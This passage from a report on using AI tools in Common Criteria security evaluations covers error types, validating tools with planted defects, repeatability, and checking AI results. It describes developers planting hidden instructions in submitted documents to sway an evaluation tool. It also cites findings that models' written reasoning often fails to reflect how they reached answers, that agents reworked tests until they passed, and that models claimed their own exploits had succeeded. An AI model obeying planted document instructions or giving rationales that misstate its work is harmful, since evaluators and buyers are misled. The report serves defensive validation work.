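A model can also misread the requirement, as GPT-5-nano did in most of the test scripts it wrote for Kozyreva and Hoque. This can lead to a wrong pass or a wrong fail. People misread requirements too, but a script that runs and produces a tidy log looks finished even when it tests the wrong thing.

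The worst error for a certificate is a convincing rationale for a wrong pass, because the certifiers judge the laboratory's work largely by the rationales in the ETR. There is no published figure for how often this happens in Common Criteria evaluations. AI models could make this error, since they can write well-organised security reports, and the best one in the RecPlast test justified every answer but got most of them wrong. Its errors were mostly false alarms, but a laboratory that made such a tool less strict might replace them with wrong passes.

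Repeated runs can give different answers, and how much they differ depends on the task. The labels in the Aalto and KONE experiment hardly changed between runs, whereas the model that reviewed a whole hardware design for Park and colleagues caught one known flaw in only half of its sessions. A hurried evaluator could rerun the tool until it returns a pass and keep only that run. Disagreement between runs can also be useful as a warning that a person should look, although a model that gives the same wrong answer every time provides no such warning.

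Finally, the same error can recur across many evaluations. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw one time in ten. Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated will both miss it about one time in a hundred. Two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same flaws, so both may still miss it close to one time in ten. Park and colleagues' model missed the planted key-protection flaws so often that a second session would usually have missed them too. If many laboratories use the same few models, hiring a different laboratory no longer guarantees an independent review.

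Human evaluators have produced at least one failure on this scale. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found that one calculation in Infineon's signature code took a varying amount of time depending on secret data. An attacker with expensive equipment and a few minutes' physical access could record enough to extract the key and clone a YubiKey 5, a widely used login token. The flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. According to heise online's news report *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by Germany's BSI needed recertification with updated software. Skilled laboratories can evidently share a blind spot for a long time. This flaw was confined to one manufacturer's library, but a blind spot in a popular AI model could affect any product with the same kind of flaw.

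### Documents written to sway the tool

All of these errors can happen by accident, but a laboratory also has to consider that someone may try to cause them, because the developer writes much of the evidence and benefits if the product passes.

Developers already shape evaluations through what they write. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect anything to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. That assumption was at least public, so a careful buyer could have objected to it.

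A language model can also be manipulated through the documents it reads, because it receives its instructions and the developer's documents both as text and does not always keep the two apart. Submitted text could therefore influence the tool's answer without changing any fact about the product. Someone trying to manipulate the result would only need to make the tool overlook a weak point, not secure an outright pass, and an evaluator who skims the same document may not notice anything wrong.

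Something similar could happen without bad intent. Patel reports that developers already copy Security Targets from earlier products, including outdated claims. If a tool becomes common, developers and their consultants will learn which wording passes and reuse it. The documents would then pass the tool's checks more often even though the products had not changed.

There is no public record of anyone manipulating an AI tool in a Common Criteria evaluation, and no measurement of how often an attempt would succeed. But a certificate can be worth enough in government sales to motivate an attempt, so a laboratory should treat every submitted document as potentially hostile input without waiting for a recorded case. Tests of the product itself are harder to influence in this way, because a document cannot change whether the router accepts the broken certificate chain. The developer's documents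 can still affect the results if the tool uses them to decide which tests to run.

### Old errors, new errors and errors AI might reduce

Omissions, misread requirements and overly generous rationales have always occurred in evaluations. Invented evidence used to be a form of misconduct, because an evaluator who records a test that never took place knows it. With AI it can also be an accident, because a model can produce the same record without anyone intending to deceive. AI also introduces new problems. A model may treat text it reads as instructions, and competing laboratories may all depend on one supplier's model.

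AI looks most promising for catching errors that come from having too much to read. A tool could search vulnerability databases for every component of a product and repeat the search on the day before certification, which might have caught the three public vulnerabilities that went unfixed for three years. It could compare the twelve cipher suites in a Security Target with the nine in a test log. In the Minerva case, a model that read the toolbox's Security Target alongside the card's could have pointed out the warning about the fast functions. Someone would still have had to establish which version the card used, and the laboratory could have replied that the function was out of scope.

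AI is less likely to help with other failures. Researchers found TPM-Fail by measuring a real chip, and document review could not have replaced that measurement. A better model also won't stop a developer from drawing a narrow evaluation boundary or choosing a lenient laboratory.

Evaluation without AI may also be getting worse. ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, warns that developers who use AI are making products too complex for people to analyse with the resources of a normal evaluation. It also warns that attackers can use AI to compare a patched program with the old version and find the flaw within minutes. The abstract offers no data, but if it is right, laboratories that refuse to use AI will also fall below today's standard of evaluation.

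### Why a wrong pass does more harm than a wrong fail

The developer will contest a wrong fail almost as soon as the laboratory sends the observation report. The developer knows the product well enough to point to the passage that the tool overlooked, and has a motive to do so because every week of delay loses money. The mistake still wastes time, and many such mistakes can wear down the evaluators' attention.

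Nobody involved has the same motive to challenge a wrong pass. The developer has the result it wanted, and the laboratory can close the job. The certifiers see a rationale, usually without handling the product, and buyers never see the ETR. Many buyers also take the certificate to mean more than it does. Interviewed for *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Mariia Bakhtina, whose research group develops the sec-certs software, agreed that to the average person "certified" sounds as if the product meets all the necessary criteria. A wrong pass usually comes to light when an outsider breaks the product, perhaps years later.

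By then the flaw may have spread to other certified products. *Chain of trust* identifies about a dozen certified components that at least 10% of all certified products rely on. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the ROCA vulnerability and found another 119 that refer to those 16. Tracing such links is slow even for governments. An Austrian health provider's incident memo went to all EU members in June 2017, but it named other products, and Estonia learned only in early September that its identity cards were affected. The country was about to hold local elections in which people could vote online with those cards.

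A laboratory hears about nearly every false alarm, because its clients object, but about almost none of the misses. If it adjusts its AI tool in response to complaints, the tool will become more lenient, and the laboratory will believe the tool is improving.

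## How a laboratory validates an AI tool before relying on it

A laboratory has to run an AI tool on documents and products with known defects to find out how often the tool misses defects. This test is the core of tool validation, which means showing, before use and after each relevant change, that a tool performs a stated task well enough.

UKAS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, a bulletin from Britain's accreditation body, asks for documented validation but sets no number of test cases and no acceptable error rate. No certification body appears to have published such figures for Common Criteria work either. A laboratory can still put together a workable procedure from basic statistics and from the aviation and car industries, which have long had rules on when engineers may trust a software tool. It has eight steps:

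1. Define the task and its limits.
2. Work out what an error could let through, and set a tolerable miss rate.
3. Build a test set from past evaluations and planted defects.
4. Run the tool on the test set several times.
5. Analyse the errors.
6. Approve the tool for a stated scope.
7. Monitor it in use.
8. Revalidate it after any change of model, prompt or document store.

### Defining the task

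The laboratory has to describe the tool's task specifically enough to test it. "For each claim in a network device's Security Target, reports whether the functional specification contradicts it or fails to support it" is testable, while "reviews Security Targets" is too vague. The laboratory also has to state the limits of the tool's use, such as the product types, languages, file formats and document lengths it will be used for.

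DO-330, the aviation standard for qualifying software tools, starts the same way. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that the user writes down what the tool must do, covering only the functions the user will rely on. The user then checks that this description is complete and tests the tool in the environment where it will run. For an AI tool, that environment includes the model version, the prompt, the search that retrieves passages, and the rule that turns the model's answers into a draft verdict. A supplier's figures for the same model with another prompt are therefore only a rough guide. Good results on one task also do not carry over to the next, as the RecPlast test showed.

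### How much rigour the tool needs

The aviation and car industries both decide how thoroughly to examine a tool based on the faults its errors could let through. In aviation, a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. FAS's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from a user group for aviation software standards, points out that a typical project uses many unqualified tools. Even the compiler, which turns source code into the program that runs on the aircraft, usually needs no qualification because engineers test the resulting program.

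If a tool needs qualification, its tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the kind of harm it could do and on how critical the aircraft software is, rated from A (most critical) to D.

| What a tool error could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the tool's result also justifies dropping or reducing other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
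| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to FAS, TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 only 14. TQL-5 requires no evidence about how the supplier developed the tool.

A laboratory's AI tool does not write the router's firmware, so the danger is that it misses an error. Which of the last two rows applies depends on how the laboratory uses the tool's result. Suppose the tool checks the design description for contradictions. If the laboratory relies on it only for that check, the bottom row applies. If the laboratory also tests fewer interfaces because the tool reported no contradictions, the row above applies. That row is stricter because, as Pothon explains, aviation relies on several successive checks to catch errors, and a tool used this way removes one of them.

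ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, reaches a similar result through two ratings. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*, the first rating, tool impact, is TI1 if there is a good argument that a malfunction cannot introduce an error or leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. The second is the confidence that the tool's mistake will be caught, which is high (TD1), medium (TD2) or lower (TD3). A tool rated TI1 or TD1 gets tool confidence level 1 and needs no qualification. TI2 with TD2 gives level 2, and TI2 with TD3 gives level 3, the strictest.

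The rating applies to a particular use of the tool, so the same software can have different levels. In *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, Guo (2022) gives the example of a simulator, which has a low impact if engineers use it for a quick look and repeat every test on real hardware, but a high impact if its results replace some of the hardware tests. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* rates the company's own conventional testing tool strictly, at level 3 for most uses, because at least one possible error would probably escape notice. There seems to be no reason to give a milder rating to an AI document checker if nobody reviews the documents it passes.

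itemis' *Tool Qualification* lists four ways to qualify a tool at level 2 or 3 under ISO 26262: a documented record of use, an evaluation of how the supplier developed the tool, validation of the tool itself, and development under a safety standard. A laboratory that rents a commercial language model can rarely inspect how the provider developed it and can't assume that the provider followed a safety standard. A long record of use is weak evidence when the tool's misses are rarely discovered. That leaves validation, which Guo lists among the methods ISO 26262 highly recommends for level 3 tools at the highest safety level.

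Neither industry has settled how to treat AI tools. At a workshop in June 2026, Charrier (*AI-Based Tooling*, 2026) asked whether such a tool could earn certification credit without human involvement, given that its results are approximate and not deterministic. Standards in preparation may provide answers. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from the same workshop, mentions an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools in the draft ISO 22440, and ED-324, an aviation standard on AI planned for the end of 2026.

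### Setting a tolerable miss rate

Both schemes set the amount of rigour required, but neither gives a number for how often a tool may miss a defect. Pothon describes the aim behind DO-330 as tools at least as dependable as the manual work they replace. To apply that aim, a laboratory needs to know how often evaluators miss defects, and nobody has published that figure. The laboratory can measure it by having evaluators work through the same test set as the tool, without telling them where the defects are.

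The tolerable miss rate also depends on how much the evaluator still checks after the tool has run. If the evaluator does the whole check and uses the tool only as a second look, a tool that misses half the defects may be worth having, as long as the evaluator doesn't become less thorough. If evaluators look only at what the tool flags, any defect it misses will also be missing from the Evaluation Technical Report.

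Some laboratories could reduce the validation work by using a conventional tool to check the model's output. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes this approach for data used in European train control. A language model generates a proposal, a formal checker accepts or rejects it, and an engineer confirms the result. Most of the validation effort then goes into the checker and its rules, since a wrong or missing rule lets errors through. This approach suits claims such as "the device offers only these nine cipher suites", but it does not help determine whether an administrator could follow the manual.

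### Measuring the errors

Four measures describe a tool that either flags an item or passes it:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real defects that the tool flags. The remainder is the miss rate.
- **Specificity** is the share of sound items that the tool passes.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flags that are right.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of passes that are right.

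Suppose the tool checks 1,000 items in the router's documents, and 20 of them contain a real defect. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it catches 18 of the defective items and misses 2. Its specificity is 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound items, or 49.

| | Real defect | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are right, a positive predictive value of 27%. An evaluator who spends 15 minutes on each of the 49 false alarms will use about twelve hours. The passes look far better, with 931 of 933 correct, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that "99.8% of passes were correct".

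That number is weak evidence of the tool's quality, because 98% of the items were sound. A program that passed everything would be correct on 98% of its passes. A tool with the same specificity that missed half the defects would reach 98.9%. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because the tool in the example is right on 949 of the 1,000 items, while the program that passes everything is right on 980.

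The developer will correct the 18 defects the tool found, but the two it missed will remain in the certified product or its documents.

Predictive values also change with the number of defects present. If a mature product has only 2 defects in 1,000 items, the same tool will raise about 52 flags, of which roughly 2 will be correct. An evaluator may conclude that the tool has got worse, when the product just has fewer defects. A laboratory should therefore set its limits for sensitivity and specificity, which do not depend on how common defects are. Both can still shift if the new product has different kinds of defects.

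### Building the test set

A laboratory's past observation reports are a good source of real defects for testing a tool. Each report describes a problem in a particular version of the developer's evidence, and the corrected version provides the same evidence without that problem. The reports contain only the defects that evaluators noticed, so a tool could find all of them and still miss everything the evaluators missed. Flaws that outsiders discovered after certification help fill this gap, but there are few of them.

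The laboratory therefore has to plant defects as well. An evaluator might delete the second management interface from a design description, change a key length in one of the two places it appears, or remove the manual's instruction for making a setting persist after a reboot. Patel's nine classes of failure are a useful checklist for this. Omissions deserve particular attention because they are easy to overlook when designing a test.

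Someone other than the prompt's author should plant the defects. The laboratory also needs two separate sets of defects, one for improving the tool and one that stays sealed until the approval test. Once the laboratory has used the sealed defects to repair a prompt, they are no longer a fair test of that prompt. Mixing the sets produces scores like the perfect one in Park and colleagues' project, where agents reworked each software test until it succeeded.

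The set also needs sound items, including some that look suspicious, so that the laboratory can measure specificity. It should include documents with hidden instructions to the model, since a developer might submit one.

The laboratory must decide before the test what counts as a catch. A flag on the right page for the wrong reason should count as a miss, because the evaluator who follows it up may find nothing and move on. Scoring hundreds of answers is tedious, so a laboratory may want a second model to do it. In aviation, as FAS explain in a separate paper, anyone qualifying a tool at the four stricter levels must also qualify the tools used to verify it, unless someone checks those tools' output. A laboratory should at least compare the scoring model's decisions with a person's on a sample that includes known misses.

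### How many planted defects are enough

Suppose the tool catches every planted defect. That does not prove that its miss rate is zero, because a mediocre tool can get lucky on a short test. If the true miss rate is *p* and the defects are independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a test contains only 20 defects, a tool with a true miss rate of 5% has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finding them all.

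To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the laboratory needs a test that a tool with a 5% miss rate would pass without a miss at most 5% of the time:

0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

It therefore needs 59 planted defects and no misses. For a miss rate below 1%, the same calculation with 0.99 in place of 0.95 gives 298.1, so it needs 299 defects. In general, *n* catches without a miss support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the miss rate.

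A rule that tolerates no misses will reject some good tools. To allow one miss, the laboratory needs 93 defects for the 5% limit and 473 for the 1% limit. It has to choose the rule before testing. One miss in a test of 59 defects only supports a limit of just under 8%, and adding defects until the result looks better invalidates the calculation.

Trying many versions on the sealed test can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose a laboratory tests ten prompts, all with a true miss rate of 5%, on 59 defects each. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one prompt finds every defect is 39%. The laboratory should choose its prompt on the development set and run only that one on the sealed test.

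A single laboratory can probably plant 59 realistic defects. Planting 299 for every task is a lot of work, so claims of a miss rate below 1% will be rare unless laboratories share the effort.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula applies only if the planted defects resemble the ones the tool will meet. Suppose 50 of the 59 are contradictory numbers and 9 are missing interfaces. A perfect score supports a 5% limit on the miss rate for that mixture, but catching all nine missing interfaces rules out only miss rates above 28% for that type. A laboratory concerned about missing interfaces needs to plant 59 of them to support the 5% limit.

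Dependence between cases also weakens the evidence. Someone who needs 60 defects may invent 12 and make five variants of each. If the tool always treats the variants of a defect alike, the test contains only 12 independent cases, and a perfect score supports a limit of 22% instead of 5%. Repeated runs on the same defect do not count as new defects either. Park and colleagues' model caught every known flaw in 54 narrow reviews, but the reviews covered the same few flaws repeatedly. The result is evidence of how consistently the model finds those flaws, but it shows little about others, so it does not support the 5.4% limit that the formula would give for 54 independent cases.

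The last problem is specific to models trained on public text, which may include many published Security Targets and certification reports. Such a model can draw its answer from the training data without comparing the documents it is given. The effect on a planted defect is hard to predict. The model might flag the altered text because it differs from the published version, or it might fill in the original wording and miss the change.

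Tests with famous vulnerabilities have the same problem. Fuzzing is a technique that bombards a program with malformed inputs. Ljepojević (2024), in the lecture *Security Testing*, cites a 2015 demonstration that a fuzzer could have found Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL library that exposed passwords and keys for two years. Reintroducing the bug is a fair test of a fuzzer, but it mostly tests a language model's recall, because the model's training data probably includes descriptions of Heartbleed.

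Developers' unpublished design documents, used with the client's consent, are the best test material because the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Documents for products certified after the model's training ended also help. A laboratory that must use published material can compare the tool's results on published and unpublished documents. A large difference would suggest that the results partly reflect material the model memorized in training. The laboratory should also keep the sealed test set away from any provider that trains on customers' inputs.

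### Repeatability is not correctness

A laboratory has to measure an AI tool's repeatability separately from its ability to find defects. The Common Criteria place high demands on reproducibility, so laboratories want a tool that gives the same answer twice. But a tool that passes everything would meet that requirement without finding any defects.

Users can reduce variation between runs by fixing the model's random seed and setting its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. Results from different models can still differ under these settings. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that lists the losses a safety-critical system must prevent. With temperature zero and the same seed, models from four vendors listed between 7 and 13 losses per system. They agreed on core themes such as injury and property damage, but this does not show that any list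 is complete. The tool's analysis of itself also lists undisclosed variation between runs as a hazard.

The laboratory should run the tool repeatedly and record how often it catches each defect, not just the average. A sensitivity of 90% can mean that the tool catches each of 20 defects nine times out of ten, or that it always catches 18 of them and never the other two. In the first case, running the tool twice and keeping every flag would raise sensitivity to 99% if the runs were independent. In the second, more runs would not help, and a person has to check for the kinds of defect the tool misses.

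Running the tool more than once also produces more false alarms. If the tool in the earlier example ran three times with independent errors and the laboratory kept every flag, the false alarms would rise from 49 to about 140. The laboratory has to decide how many runs to use and how to combine their results, then validate the runs and the combining method together.

Agents are harder to validate because each step depends on the response to the step before. One run may spend its time on the router's web interface and the next on its encrypted management channel, so two runs that find nothing may have examined different parts of the device. It is more sensible to require every run to complete a fixed list of searches and tests, and let the agent choose its other steps, than to require identical paths, which would remove much of the agent's value. An ordinary program can confirm that the required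 searches and tests took place. The laboratory can then plant flaws in a test device and count how often the agent finds each one over many complete runs.

### Approving and monitoring the tool

The laboratory needs to trace each miss to its cause, because it cannot work out what to repair from an average error rate. The search may not have returned the relevant passage, the model may have misread it, or the final rule may have discarded a correct warning. Changing the prompt would fix at most one of these. Several misses of the same kind are a reason to narrow the tool's scope, even if the average error rate is acceptable.

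The approval should state the task, the product types, the exact configuration, the measured error rates with their limits, and the uses that remain forbidden. For instance, it might allow the tool to compare Security Targets with functional specifications for network devices but not for smartcards, and forbid using the results as a reason to reduce testing. According to FAS, people who use qualified tools in aviation must likewise use them as intended in their qualification and understand how to do so.

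A laboratory can monitor the tool by planting known defects in its routine work, provided that somebody removes them before they reach a real report. This gives much more information for the same effort than having an evaluator recheck a random sample of the tool's passes. In the worked example, the 933 passes contain two missed defects, so a random sample of 100 has only a 20% chance of including at least one of them. A laboratory could recheck 100 passes in every evaluation and find no missed defects for a long time. Random samples are still worth taking because they can reveal kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant.

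### Revalidating after a change

In aviation, FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls for a change impact analysis whenever a previously qualified verification tool or its operating environment changes, and then for the user to verify or qualify the tool again. This is a burden even with conventional tools. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that checks software mathematically, warns that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need a new qualification.

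Language models make the impact analysis difficult. With ordinary software, an engineer can compare two versions of the code and work out which functions an update touches, but nobody can do that reliably with two versions of a large model. Unless the laboratory has good evidence that a change is harmless, it should assume that the change could affect every task, and it should repeat the whole validation.

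Some changes come from the provider. A laboratory can often choose a pinned version, a dated release that the provider undertakes not to alter, instead of a general name that always leads to the newest model. Pinning is clearly better, but the provider may still change filters or other software around the model, and it will eventually retire the version, so the laboratory has to revalidate on the provider's timetable. If the laboratory runs the model on its own computers, it can check that the file is unchanged, but it still has to control the software that runs the model.

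To detect silent updates, the laboratory can run a small fixed set of cases before each evaluation and compare the answers with earlier ones. The best cases are ones the tool has always answered the same way, so that any difference stands out. A sudden change is a reason to stop and investigate. Unchanged answers are only weak evidence that the tool still works as well as before, because a few dozen cases can easily miss a decline in its ability to find one kind of defect.

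Other changes come from the laboratory itself. Rewording one sentence of the prompt to reduce false alarms may lower sensitivity, so even a small edit needs a new test. Adding a client's evidence to the document store should not require revalidation, because the validation should already have covered that kind of input. But the store also holds shared reference material, such as the standards, guidance and worked examples, which is part of the tool. Adding a new set of errata to this material can change which passages the search returns for every work unit, so it calls for revalidation.

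If the laboratory automates the test, repeating it may take only hours. A laboratory that uses the same sealed set of defects after every update will gradually fit the tool to that set, so it should replace some of the defects each time. Preparing the replacements takes more work than repeating the test.

### What AIS 50 covers

The BSI, which runs Germany's certification scheme, already has guidance on a related subject in AIS 50, "Guidance for tool-supported and automated software testing", one of its application notes (AIS). *New BSI guide* (2021), an announcement from Fraunhofer FOKUS, the research institute that wrote the first companion guide, explains that AIS 50 covers all types of automated, tool-based software testing, such as fuzzing, static code analysis and checks against secure coding rules. AIS 50 provides the framework, and companion guides on specific topics are meant to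 add detail and make evaluations easier to compare.

So far the guides deal only with fuzzing. BSI's *Notes on Application and Interpretation (AIS)* lists two annexes to AIS 50: a fuzzing primer and a template for reporting fuzzing in the ETR's sections on tests and vulnerability assessment. AIS 50, as Fraunhofer FOKUS describes it, would seem to cover a model that writes and runs tests, but not one that reads design documents, since that model tests no software.

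Fuzzing also shows how a field can standardise an automated method without knowing its miss rate. Ljepojević lists assessing the risk that remains when fuzzing finds nothing as an open problem. UL 2900, a series of standards for the security of network-connected products, instead prescribes a minimum amount of testing. In his summary, a fuzzer that builds its inputs from knowledge of the protocol must complete more than a million independent test cases or run for eight hours. One that alters valid samples must complete more than five million or run for eight hours.

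If a scheme requires an AI agent to search for at least eight hours, a certifier can easily verify that it did, and the laboratory can't give up after ten minutes. But in eight hours an agent could examine much of a router or keep repeating the same tests. A scheme that sets a minimum search time should also ask how many planted flaws the agent finds within that time.

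## How evaluators check an individual AI result

Validation gives a laboratory an error rate for its tool, but that rate doesn't show whether a particular result is correct. If the tool reports that the router's manual contradicts the design description, the evaluator needs to check that specific result, a step called output verification.

An AI result is easier to check when the tool reports a flaw than when it reports finding none. If an AI agent reports that a malformed packet crashes a router, the evaluator can send the packet and watch what happens. If the agent reports that it could not crash the router, the evaluator has no specific packet to test, and a second search may miss whatever the first one missed. Much of the evidence for a pass verdict comes from searches that found nothing, so the results that matter most for a certificate are often the hardest to check.

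### Statements about documents

Suppose a tool drafts the sentence "Section 4.2 of the functional specification describes every parameter of the management interface." The evaluator first confirms that Section 4.2 exists in the version under evaluation and contains any words the tool quotes from it. An ordinary program can check every citation in a report this way, so there is no reason to check only a few.

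Next, the evaluator reads the passage to see whether it supports the statement. Section 4.2, for example, might name every parameter but leave out the permitted values. The models in the RecPlast test often failed at this step.

Finally, the evaluator has to look for passages that contradict the tool's answer, a step that is easy to forget. The tool cites evidence for its answer, so all its citations can be accurate even if an appendix contradicts them. The evaluator can find such passages by, for example, searching all the documents for the interface's name and the names of its settings. An ordinary text search is better for this than the tool's own search, which will probably miss the same passage again.

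### Test results

The evaluator has to rerun an AI-generated test on the right product. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the CEM text used in CCRA evaluations, requires a router under test to have the same unique reference and configuration as the one in the Security Target (ST). If the developer delivers new firmware halfway through, a log from the old build no longer counts. The evaluator also compares the captured network traffic with the test plan to confirm that the script sent the intended certificate.

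If the router rejects the connection, the evaluator must confirm that it did so for the right reason. The router's audit log is important here because, as Patel points out, an encrypted capture often hides the reason. ND iTC (2025), the technical community that writes the evaluation activities for network devices, does not accept a log entry that only records a problem with the certificate. The entry must identify the certificate and include a specific reason, such as an expired date or a failed signature check. If the test presented a chain with a broken link but the log records an expired certificate, the router has not passed, because it might accept a broken chain whose dates are valid.

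As a control, the evaluator repairs the broken link, changes nothing else and repeats the test. If the router still refuses the connection, something other than the link is causing the refusal.

A test result can also come from the test itself rather than the software being tested. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search by teams of AI agents for flaws in open-source software. One test seemed to confirm that the cryptographic library wolfSSL leaked a secret number, but the test had detected its own computation of that number. Running the test without the library would probably have exposed the mistake.

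### Reported vulnerabilities

The same project shows why reproducing a flaw is better than arguing about it. All ten AI reviewers agreed that the OpenSSL library had a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered copies and observing how the program reacts to each. Another agent, which had not seen their discussion, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have had no difference to observe.

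In an actual attack, when the program finds correctly formatted padding, it has recovered a wrong key, which fails the next check in the same way as bad padding. The reviewers had all assumed that it would be the real key.

The tool that writes an exploit should not decide whether it worked. *Ulysses* (2026), which describes a system for building web exploits, warns that a model judging its own exploit can wrongly claim success. An evaluator can avoid this by storing a random value in a protected file on the router before the attack. The exploit has worked only if it returns that value.

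The attack also has to work in the evaluated configuration. A flaw in a service may not affect the verdict if the manual instructs administrators to switch that service off, provided that following the instruction disables the service and it stays disabled after a reboot. For network devices, however, the evaluator cannot dismiss a remote attack just because it uses a function for which the ST makes no claim, since the ND iTC expects the analysis to consider remotely exploitable vulnerabilities in the whole device.

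Failing to reproduce a flaw does not prove that it is absent. Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected an overflow in lcms2, a colour management library, because the smallest file that triggered it was 174 MB and no attacker seemed likely to deliver one. After a human overrode them, an agent with a different assignment found a 4.8 KB trigger, and the flaw was assigned CVE-2026-41254. The ND iTC therefore provides for three outcomes for a suspected flaw: proven, disproved, or in need of further investigation. An evaluator who runs out of time should record that the flaw needs further investigation.

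### Machine-checked proofs

An AI tool can also write a mathematical proof that a design has some property, and a proof checker can confirm every step. The evaluator still needs to check whether the theorem is about this router, but does not have to repeat the checker's work.

Suppose the ST claims that the router accepts only certificates with a valid chain, and the tool proves this for the function that verifies chains. The theorem can be true even if one management interface never calls that function, in which case the ST's claim could still be false. The evaluator has to check that the theorem matches the wording of the claim and that the modelled code matches the build under evaluation. The CEM helps a little by requiring a plain-language explanation with a formal specification, but an AI model may have written that explanation too.

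The evaluator needs to check a proof's assumptions just as carefully. A proof that a key never leaves the device may assume that the debugging port is off, which the evaluator can test. If the mathematical model does not represent time, the proof does not cover timing leaks like the one in TPM-Fail. Some proof systems let an author mark a step as assumed and prove it later, so the evaluator should have the checker list everything the proof assumes.

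### Searches that find nothing

Evaluators can check some negative claims by breaking them into a list of positive ones. For example, to check that no claimed cipher suite is missing, the evaluator can require the tool to produce a table with a row for each of the twelve claimed suites, showing a successful connection for each. A blank row is easier to notice than an omission in a paragraph. This method works when the evaluator knows the full list in advance, so it can't be used for unknown vulnerabilities.

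For those, the evaluator can at least establish where the agent searched. The CEM groups attacks under headings such as bypassing a security function, tampering with it, monitoring it for leaks and exploiting misuse. In a table with the router's interfaces as rows and these headings as columns, an empty cell means that the agent tried no attack of that kind on that interface. The evaluator can also measure which parts of the code the tests executed. Coverage is most useful for revealing gaps, because executing a faulty line does not always expose the fault, as the FFmpeg flaw showed.

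Planted flaws give a rough idea of how much a clean result is worth. Suppose that, before the search, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the router has an exploitable flaw of a certain kind. If the agent finds 80% of such flaws when someone plants them in a copy of the firmware, a clean search lowers that chance to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%.

Park and colleagues' model detected 15% of planted key-protection flaws. At that rate, a clean search lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 17.5%. The 20% is a guess, and real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, but the comparison shows that "no flaw found" can be weak evidence that no flaw exists.

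An evaluator also learns more from a second method than from a second run of the same agent. The ND iTC already requires an automated port scan, which finds network services that the documents may not mention, and recommends fuzzing. With one day available, an evaluator would usually learn more by fuzzing the developer's own protocol code than by rerunning the agent.

The laboratory needs a log of what the search tried. The ND iTC requires the name, version, parameters and results of every test tool. An AI agent's own summary is not a substitute for a log, so the software that runs the agent should record each file it opens, each command and each response.

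### Why a rationale does not prove that the work took place

A tool might report, "I compared all 31 interfaces with the Security Target and found no omissions." The model generated that sentence the same way as the rest of its output, and could have produced it after comparing only 20 interfaces or none.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) surveys research testing whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. It reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) placed hints in their prompts and found that models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that a model often keeps writing out reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

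*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a written explanation sufficient if it contains the information needed to reach the answer, and necessary if the model relied on it. An evaluator who reads the explanation can judge whether it is sufficient, but not whether it is necessary.

Some evidence is positive. Emmons and colleagues (2025), also cited in the survey, found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. But *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a laboratory cannot establish it once for a tool and assume it always holds.

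How the model reached a result matters more for some claims than for others. If a rationale cites a contradiction between two passages, and the passages do contradict each other, the finding is valid however the model reached it. Evaluators cannot confirm a claim to have searched everywhere in the same way, because even a complete log proves only that the tool opened a document, not that it would have recognised a problem there.

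### One reported flaw, followed to its verdict

The evaluator also has to rate the attack potential needed to exploit a confirmed flaw, and compare it with the attack potential of the attacker the router has to resist. A confirmed flaw therefore does not automatically fail the router.

Suppose an agent working only from public firmware and manuals finds a memory error that lets an attacker skip the router's login. The evaluator reproduces it on the evaluated build, and the exploit returns the random value from the protected file. The evaluation uses AVA_VAN.1, the component in the evaluation activities for network devices, so the router must withstand attackers with "Basic" attack potential.

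The CEM assigns points to five factors. The times and skills in this table are invented, but the points are the CEM's.

| Factor | Expert without AI | Points | Less skilled attacker with an AI agent | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Five weeks | 7 | Four days | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity (access) | Easy, less than a day | 1 | Easy, less than a day | 1 |
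| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | | 5 |

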